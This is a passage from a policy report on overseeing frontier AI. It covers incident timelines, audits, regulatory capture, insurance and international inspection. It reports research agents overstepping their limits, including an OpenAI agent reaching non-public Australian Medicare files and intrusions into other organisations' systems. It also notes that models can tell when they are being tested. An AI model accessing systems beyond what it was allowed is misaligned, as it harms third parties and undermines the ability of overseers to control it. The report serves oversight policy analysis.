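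Public information then came mainly from the two companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment, while others called for more transparency. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published a week later, contrasts the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short one.

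Two private non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, saw more than any other outsiders. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report, which names three investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including the models' written reasoning. The investigators took no payment. They stated that, except where their report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

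This was more access than outsiders usually get, and Greenblatt, one of the three, calls it an excellent precedent. But the scope the investigators agreed with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach had spread, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Greenblatt also notes that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, and that this too was outside the scope.

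A safety regulator would have started with the questions that the agreement left out. OpenAI wrote about some of them in its own report. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

Official investigations began later. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his inquiry in September and served the subpoena to compel OpenAI to provide more details about the security of its models. Reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers had appeared the day before. The European Commission could not yet enforce its rules when the attack happened.

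The breach was part of a larger pattern. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. Newspapers reported that the US Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, was among those affected.

### Who knew about the Medicare portal, and when

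In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are in Canberra time, so the breach is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in the United States.

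| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI's security team nor the government has recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded it but has not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| One agency has OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute do not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

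OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited about a month, then emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. using the agency's public address for reporting security flaws. The agency's cybersecurity team did not find the email until the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agency told the national cybersecurity centre the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

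The AI Safety Institute, the only federal body set up to understand this kind of model, heard about the email nine days after it arrived, as did the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to notify people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* gives a second explanation, that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical counterparts. Both explanations are believable, but neither would justify a month's delay if the agent had got into a hospital's drug records.

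After OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It has published the review's recommendations but not the full report. The police did not investigate. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that by November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

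### What more staff would not have changed

The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. For the first 83 of those days, the government had received no message from OpenAI. A larger staff could have shortened the other nine, since someone on duty could have read OpenAI's email within an hour of its arrival. A simple rule about whom to tell next might have saved most of a week at almost no cost.

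Better defences might also have caught the agent in June. But Services Australia already had a 24-hour cybersecurity centre, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. More analysts would have improved the odds somewhat, but it seems unlikely that they would have recognised the intrusion for what it was, since it was the country's first by an AI company's research agent.

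OpenAI could have shortened the months of delay before the email, as it soon showed. It began monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. The delay fell from 83 days to two without any new law or public staff, but it took a national scandal.

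OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone of a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Anthropic also told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no breach in Australia similar to OpenAI's. That may well be right, but no Australian official had the records, the legal power or the computing budget to check.

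The Hugging Face case also suggests that more staff cannot make up for a lack of access. Even with ten times as many testers, CAISI would have had no right to enter OpenAI's premises and no reason to know that the internal model existed. More staff would have helped afterwards, when a public team could have done the work that METR and Redwood Research did, if OpenAI had invited it.

Staffing still matters. The UK institute could have put a team with the right skills into OpenAI within days, while the Australian institute might have struggled to do so. If both had received the same legal powers in July, the UK institute would have learned much more by using them.

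### What the remedies would cost

Higher pay is the simplest remedy. Giving 100 technical staff an extra £100,000 a year each would cost the UK institute £10 million a year before pensions and taxes, about 15% of its budget. That is little compared with the damage a missed danger could do. The objections are mostly political. The best-paid testers would earn more than the prime minister, and engineers in other departments would ask why they are paid less. Companies can also raise their own offers, so the institute would narrow the pay gap but not close it.

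Governments can borrow experts through secondments instead of hiring them. A university, company or other agency lends someone for a year or two, and the host may pay only a normal government salary. Secondments are quick to arrange, but the expert tends to leave soon after learning the job. An engineer on loan from an AI developer shouldn't inspect that developer or its rivals, so there are few important tasks they can do. Universities and the security teams of banks are better sources of staff.

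A levy on AI developers could fund their regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would pay $40 million a year under a 0.1% levy, four times what Congress set aside for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, but caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a company that reports a loss pays nothing. The same cap could exempt an AI developer that spends all its revenue on computing power. A levy on revenue, or on the amount of computing power used in training, would avoid this. Either would leave the regulator's income dependent on the industry's growth unless the legislature guaranteed a minimum.

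Mandatory access need not be expensive. If a government placed five permanent inspectors at each of six developers, much as the NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, the 30 inspectors would cost $9 million a year at $300,000 each. For comparison, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach took three people and six days on site. The larger drawback is the risk of leaks, because every inspector who can reach a model's weights is another person a thief or foreign government might target. To reduce that risk, inspectors could do most of their work on the developer's own machines, and the developer could limit copying while leaving them free to choose what to examine.

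METR wants companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and to have the worst cases investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Governments have a working model for such investigations in the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes as well as accidents involving railways, ships and pipelines. It can compel evidence but doesn't regulate airlines. It has around 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million, and a body that handled only serious AI incidents could be much smaller. The main benefit of such a body would be that the company under investigation no longer chose the questions.

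Mandatory reporting would have changed the Medicare timeline most clearly. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. With a 15-day deadline, it would have known 14 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. To do that, a law would also have to require the monitoring that OpenAI now does voluntarily.

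Governments that require incident reports need enough staff to read them. If developers carried out two billion agent runs in a year and one in a million produced a reportable incident, officials would receive 2,000 reports. At two working days per report, they would need about 18 full-time staff. A government that passed the law without hiring them would have the same problem as Services Australia had with its inbox, but on a larger scale. It could reduce the load by asking for immediate notice of serious cases and a monthly summary of the rest, though companies would then decide which cases were serious.

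Australia plans to try several of these remedies together. On 10 November the government announced a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review behind the plan is more tentative, recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, with no start date. It also recommends that the AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs, although ministers have already said the institute will assess the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and has an interest in their being hired, asked where those people were in the plan.

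## Reliance on industry and private auditors, and the risk of capture

Many of the people Australia's new regulator needs already work for AI developers. A public body that can't hire them can ask the companies for advice or rely on private auditors, which is quicker and cheaper than building a public staff. But the advice then comes from the companies the body oversees, and those companies usually choose and pay the auditors.

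*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel finds drawbacks in the common ways of passing knowledge to regulators. Regulatory sandboxes can lead to favouritism, secondments encourage people to move back and forth between government and industry, and an advisory council's value depends on its members.

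The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or standards body serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that capture requires both an outcome that harms the public interest and industry influence that caused it. By this definition, it isn't capture when a developer persuades a regulator to drop a useless test, or when a legislature writes a bad law without industry's help.

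### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most for AI.

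| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the United States its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meeting legislators in private or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories, which affects what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
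| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the only people who understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stalling the work of a standards committee |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending NIST many comments on its draft framework |
| Private threats | 0 | Threatening an official with a lawsuit |

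Five other channels came up in three to six interviews each. They include the movement of people between government and industry jobs (the "revolving door") and the capture of private auditors and standards bodies.

Most of this influence is legal, and it can sway even honest, careful officials. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have more data than anyone else and can easily produce more. This is a serious advantage on catastrophic risk, because a developer that decides which dangerous abilities to test for and which results to share strongly influences what a regulator worries about.

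Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory predicts instead that established companies will support strict rules to keep competitors out. Only three interviewees discussed this possibility. One thought it didn't apply to an industry with billion-dollar training runs, presumably because the cost already keeps most competitors out.

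*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers of this kind, but argues against a central AI regulator. It warns that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, would try to use the regulator to protect themselves. This is a good objection to an agency with power over every use of AI, but a much weaker one to an agency that deals only with catastrophic risk, since a rule on testing models for biological weapons would not protect lawyers from competition.

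The figures in the table show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer's own list may have prompted some answers, and Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy. Some expected the revolving door to matter more once governments passed rules, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. The EU and several American states have since passed such rules, so the 2024 interviews probably understate the revolving door's importance.

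Industry influence on academics could also affect expert surveys, since many panellists work at universities. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Such ties don't prove bias. The 272 experts, most of whom worked in research, rated developers as highly responsible for nearly every risk, so any influence from industry money hadn't made them lenient on that question.

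### Who writes the standards

Companies have more money and staff for standards work than most other participants. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% came from civil society. The imbalance is large, although a headcount doesn't show who wrote which clause.

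Cost explains much of industry's dominance of standards committees. Members are generally unpaid, so they or their employers cover their time and travel. An expert who spends one day a week on a standard might cost an employer €40,000 a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but a charity with a budget of €500,000 would be spending 8% of it on one committee. The EU subsidises a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses, which helps, but companies can spend far more.

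National standards organisations cast the votes that approve a European standard, which limits what any one company can do. But companies also sit on the national committees that decide how to vote, and the drafters settle most of the text before the vote.

Standards written without developers would probably be unworkable, because outsiders may not know how long a test takes, whether a model can tell when it is being tested, or which records a company already keeps. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge. The best supporting example is aviation, where regulators accept DO-178C even though industry engineers did much of the work on it.

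Aircraft manufacturers lose sales when their planes crash, and a regulator can refuse to certify their designs. AI developers face less pressure of either kind. It would make sense to let their engineers explain what is feasible but give them no special say in how much danger the public should accept, because that is not an engineering question.

Committees can also use the rivalry between developers to guard against capture. California's new law on AI auditors, SB 813, requires the state to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An engineer from one company can point out when a rival's proposal merely serves that rival's interests. This won't work when all the companies would benefit from the same weak requirement.

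### Licensing private regulators

Some researchers would hand most of the work of regulating AI to private organisations and have the government oversee them. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would license private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, and developers would buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulator would decide how to control its clients, for example through hardware, risk-assessment tools or complaint procedures.

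*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that the government set outcomes instead of writing technical requirements. Private regulators would have to show that their methods achieve these outcomes, and those that fail could lose their licence. In theory, they could then compete by being cheaper or easier to work with, but not by being lenient. They could also pay higher salaries than public bodies can.

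The proposal depends on the government measuring outcomes, which is very hard for rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, but a careless private regulator lets its clients create a 5% chance. After three years, there would still be an 86% chance that the regulator's clients had caused no catastrophe (0.95³). The government would have to judge the regulator by something else, such as how its clients' models perform in tests, and experts disagree about those tests.

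Paying private regulators properly is also difficult. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of regulatory markets to compare incentives, and warns against rewarding private regulators only for the violations they catch. For example, close monitoring might cost a private regulator $5 million a year, while the government pays it $20 million for each violation the regulator finds. If developers follow the rules under close monitoring, the regulator finds nothing and loses $5 million. It then has a reason to monitor less, which gives developers a reason to break the rules again.

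The study's alternative is to reward private regulators every year unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. If the reward is $8 million, a careless regulator saves $5 million on monitoring but risks losing the $8 million. Monitoring pays only if:

chance that the government discovers the failure × $8 million > $5 million

The government would have to discover more than 62.5% of such failures. A larger reward would lower that figure. Delegating the routine work can save on staff, but the government will always need some experts of its own who can tell when a private regulator has done its job badly.

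### What California and Illinois enacted

SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

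Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to use one. The agency must consider grounds for suspending an auditor, including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity, but the list doesn't include failing to keep risk below a set level, which was the central condition in Clark and Hadfield's proposal.

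A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of a company's compliance with California's AI laws without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). But to register, auditors mostly pay a fee and supply information, and the state says it endorses no one on the list. Auditors may not review their own work or hold an interest that would impair their independence, though accepting a reasonable fee doesn't count.

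Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require audits of large AI developers.

| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
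| Must developers have an audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, at market rates | The developer, which hires the auditor |
| What can the auditor see? | What the developer agrees to show | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules |
| Who receives the report? | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions |
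| What follows a bad report? | No set consequence for the developer | Possible fines if the developer broke the law |
| Does a good report help in court? | It may count as evidence but doesn't settle the case | The law gives injured people no right to sue under it |

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal obligations and whether its internal controls work (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Those obligations are mainly to write a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that follows a lax framework. The audit is also annual, so a developer may have replaced a model before anyone audits how it handled that model.

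The access rules are much better than California's. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must get all necessary materials, and that the developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

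California gives auditors no right of access, but AB 1405 requires them to describe any material gaps in the evidence they received. These descriptions are useful to a careful reader if the developer chooses to share the report.

Congress could change this before the first Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new audit duties. DLA Piper describes another draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. That would come closer to a regulatory market than either state law.

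### Whether industry captured these laws

A September 2026 Gizmodo headline called the two California laws "AI Industry-Approved". OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An endorsement is poor evidence of capture, because a company may support a law that is good for the public. It may also want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors bear the same cost. The former congressional staffer in the interview study gave this second reason why large companies sometimes favour regulation.

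In 2025, industry associations including TechCA opposed California's AB 1405, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2029.

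The changes to SB 813 are harder to interpret. Developers lost a valuable protection in court, but the public also lost a system in which private bodies could withdraw a model's certificate. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source, so the idea didn't come directly from a developer. By Wei and colleagues' definition, shortening the employment ban would be capture only if it harms the public and resulted from industry influence. Harm to the public seems likely, but the drafts don't show who asked for the change.

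### What happened when other companies paid their auditors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet the firm approved misleading accounts. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI might have only six possible clients, so losing one could cost it a sixth of its income.

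Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies listed on American stock markets still pay their auditors, but independent directors now hire them, and auditors can't sell many kinds of consulting to the same client. A public oversight board inspects the auditors' work. An accounting firm also can't audit a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. AB 1405 has no comparable rule for auditors who join companies they have just audited.

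These reforms did not make auditors reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong, and the inspectors tend to pick risky cases. Still, financial auditors often fall short even though they have detailed rules for what a company's accounts must contain. AI auditors will have much less guidance. Illinois tells them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which explain how to gather evidence but not how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

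Credit rating agencies have a worse record. The companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models and an unexpected fall in house prices were partly to blame, but issuers could also take their business to whichever agency offered the best rating.

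The same could happen with AI audits. If each auditor has a one-in-five chance of wrongly approving a careless developer, and the developer can quietly consult three of them, the chance that at least one will approve it is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Under SB 813, payment may not depend on the result of an assessment, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they had approached would help.

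Financial regulators made ratings more valuable by writing rules that let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. Issuers then needed a good rating whether or not investors believed it. The presumption of reasonable care in the early version of SB 813 could similarly have made a certificate worth buying even from a certifier that nobody trusted. California was right to drop the presumption, at least until auditors have a record that courts can examine.

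The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to record a factory falsely as meeting the pollution limit. These factories also reduced their pollution.

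The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than an assessment of a company's safety culture. But Illinois could adopt the same arrangement cheaply. Developers would pay the state, and the state would choose the auditor from a list of qualified firms. If the choice were random, a developer might get an auditor who doesn't know its systems well, but that seems better than having one that needs to please it.

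### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have offered outsiders closer access than an annual audit would give. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting outside evaluators within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see a model before its release and notice problems that nobody had thought to put in a report. The evaluator could also follow up over months, which METR and Redwood Research could not do in their six days at OpenAI. But a developer that voluntarily promises to host evaluators can choose them, limit what they examine and dismiss them. The promise would be worth much more with a published contract that let evaluators report serious dangers directly to a public authority and required the company to explain any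 dismissal.

People who work alongside a company's staff every day may also come to see things as the staff do. Wei and colleagues call this cultural capture, and one of their interviewees thought AI auditors were already exposed to it because they attend the same events as people in the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each may stay at one plant. AI developers could rotate their evaluators too, although each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

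### Insurers as overseers

An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the mistake, so it has a better reason than an auditor to be strict. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry that found insurers increasingly consider more than whether an operator meets the legal minimum.

This incentive is weakest for the largest harms, because every policy has a limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would save the public as a whole an average of $500 million a year (0.005 × $100 billion), but it would save the insurer only $2.5 million (0.005 × $500 million), so the insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount than that. A developer that responded only to its premium would reject the safeguard if it cost more than $2.5 million a year.

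Some insurers may exclude AI from their policies because they have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on. If a legislature required more cover than any insurer would offer, the law would in effect ban the activity that needed the insurance.

The American nuclear industry has partly solved this problem by sharing the risk. If the cost of an accident exceeds the plant operator's insurance, every operator has to contribute, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. One of the 272 experts proposed a similar mutual for AI developers. However, nuclear operators also answer to a public regulator that can shut down a plant, and they can't escape it by changing insurers.

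## Risks that cross borders

Unlike a nuclear plant, a trained AI model is a file that can be copied to a country with a weaker regulator. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy in a little over two hours. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. A country can therefore license every developer within its borders and still suffer an attack by someone using a model built elsewhere.

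A rival can also copy much of what a model does without having its weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs (distillation). According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

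The United States has tried to address the problem alone by controlling hardware. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all such access could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. This would delay the company's models but not stop them. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba is already training its next flagship model on its own chips. Export controls also don't make Chinese developers test their models more carefully.

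Export controls depend on other countries. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes equipment for producing advanced chips. The Dutch foreign minister opposes an American bill to tighten limits on selling such equipment to China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Governments face much the same competitive pressure as companies, and no authority above them can impose a common rule. In September, President Trump cited American leadership as his reason for not wanting new guardrails (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions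 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

### What international groups of experts propose

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The scientists argue that losing control of an AI system, or seriously misusing one, could harm everyone, wherever the developer is based, so no country can protect itself alone.

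In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems: no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about any of this. They also wanted governments to register large training runs, and wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on an international audit of its rules. In Venice that September, they called for an international body to link national safety authorities. In a statement from Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

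The statements carry some weight because Chinese and Western scientists signed the same text, but the signatories weren't negotiating for their governments. Some of the red lines are also easier to check than others. A tester can see whether a model copies itself to another computer, but it is much harder to show that a model isn't deceiving the tester.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, summarises evidence without recommending specific policies. It warns that pre-release testing has become less reliable, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. International inspectors would have the same difficulty as a developer's own staff.

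In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could make progress on that without first agreeing which AI abilities are intolerable.

### Common standards that each country adopts

Banking has a light form of international regulation. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. It has no legal power, so its members write the rules into their own law, and the committee publishes reviews of how far they have done so.

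An international agreement on AI standards could begin with those that ISO's committees already write. Anyone could check whether a country had adopted the standards, but checking whether its developers followed them would require national authorities to run comparable tests and share the results. Compliance would be harder to check than in banking, where an accountant can recalculate a bank's capital ratio, because experts still dispute how to measure a model's dangerous capabilities.

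Any government could refuse to adopt the standard or delay it. The Basel Committee finished its latest banking rules in 2017, and the United States still hadn't put them into force at the end of 2025. The EU then postponed its own rules on trading risks, partly so that European banks wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Fear of a competitive disadvantage can evidently weaken a standard even among allies who helped write it.

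Bank supervisors have some power over foreign banks, which need a licence to open a branch, but a foreign AI developer can put its model's weights on the internet without any such permission.

### An inspectorate for computing power

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI. The IAEA's inspectors measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare their findings with each country's accounts. They aim to detect the loss of eight kilograms of weapon-ready plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month.

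An AI inspectorate would count chips instead. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) in three months, or about 7.9 million seconds, is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

A cluster of 32,000 chips would draw tens of megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if a better training method cut the computing needed tenfold, 3,200 chips would be enough, and far more data centres are that size.

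Inspectors would also have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work on the same chips, without learning the developer's secrets. Researchers have proposed hardware that records its own use in a form outsiders can verify, but nobody has shown that it would work against a government determined to cheat. Even the initial count of chips would be doubtful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, Anews reports.

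Some countries have refused nuclear inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002. The treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of other members. An AI inspectorate with a similar exemption for the leading powers would be nearly useless, because the United States and China have the most advanced models and would be the main countries to inspect.

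A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites for 13 years. It shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. But AI models would be harder to check than missiles, because they can be copied and sent abroad electronically during an inspection.

### National licences and an international minimum

In civil aviation, each country issues its own licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for aircraft and pilots, among other things. Countries must recognise one another's certificates if the issuing country meets these standards. ICAO audits the national authorities, not the airlines.

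Countries enforce international aviation standards by penalising other countries that fall short. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's aviation authority didn't meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't add US routes until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in 2023. Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries whose rules met a minimum standard, and certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them specialised AI chips.

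The auditors would have to verify that a national authority had legal powers and competent staff, and that it rejected unsafe models. They could do much of this without seeing model weights. But they can only audit a country that has a licensing authority, and neither the United States nor Britain has one for advanced AI. A country with a large home market could also choose to lose some exports rather than submit to the audit.

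The comparison with aviation fails for the people whom regulators most need to stop. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can stop it, but a terrorist can download a foreign model despite an import ban. The ban mostly stops honest businesses.

Aviation also shows why countries shouldn't trust one another's licences unconditionally. The FAA mistakenly certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and countries that relied on its work repeated the mistake. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. An AI agreement should likewise leave each country free to suspend a system that another country still licenses.

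### What exists in December 2026

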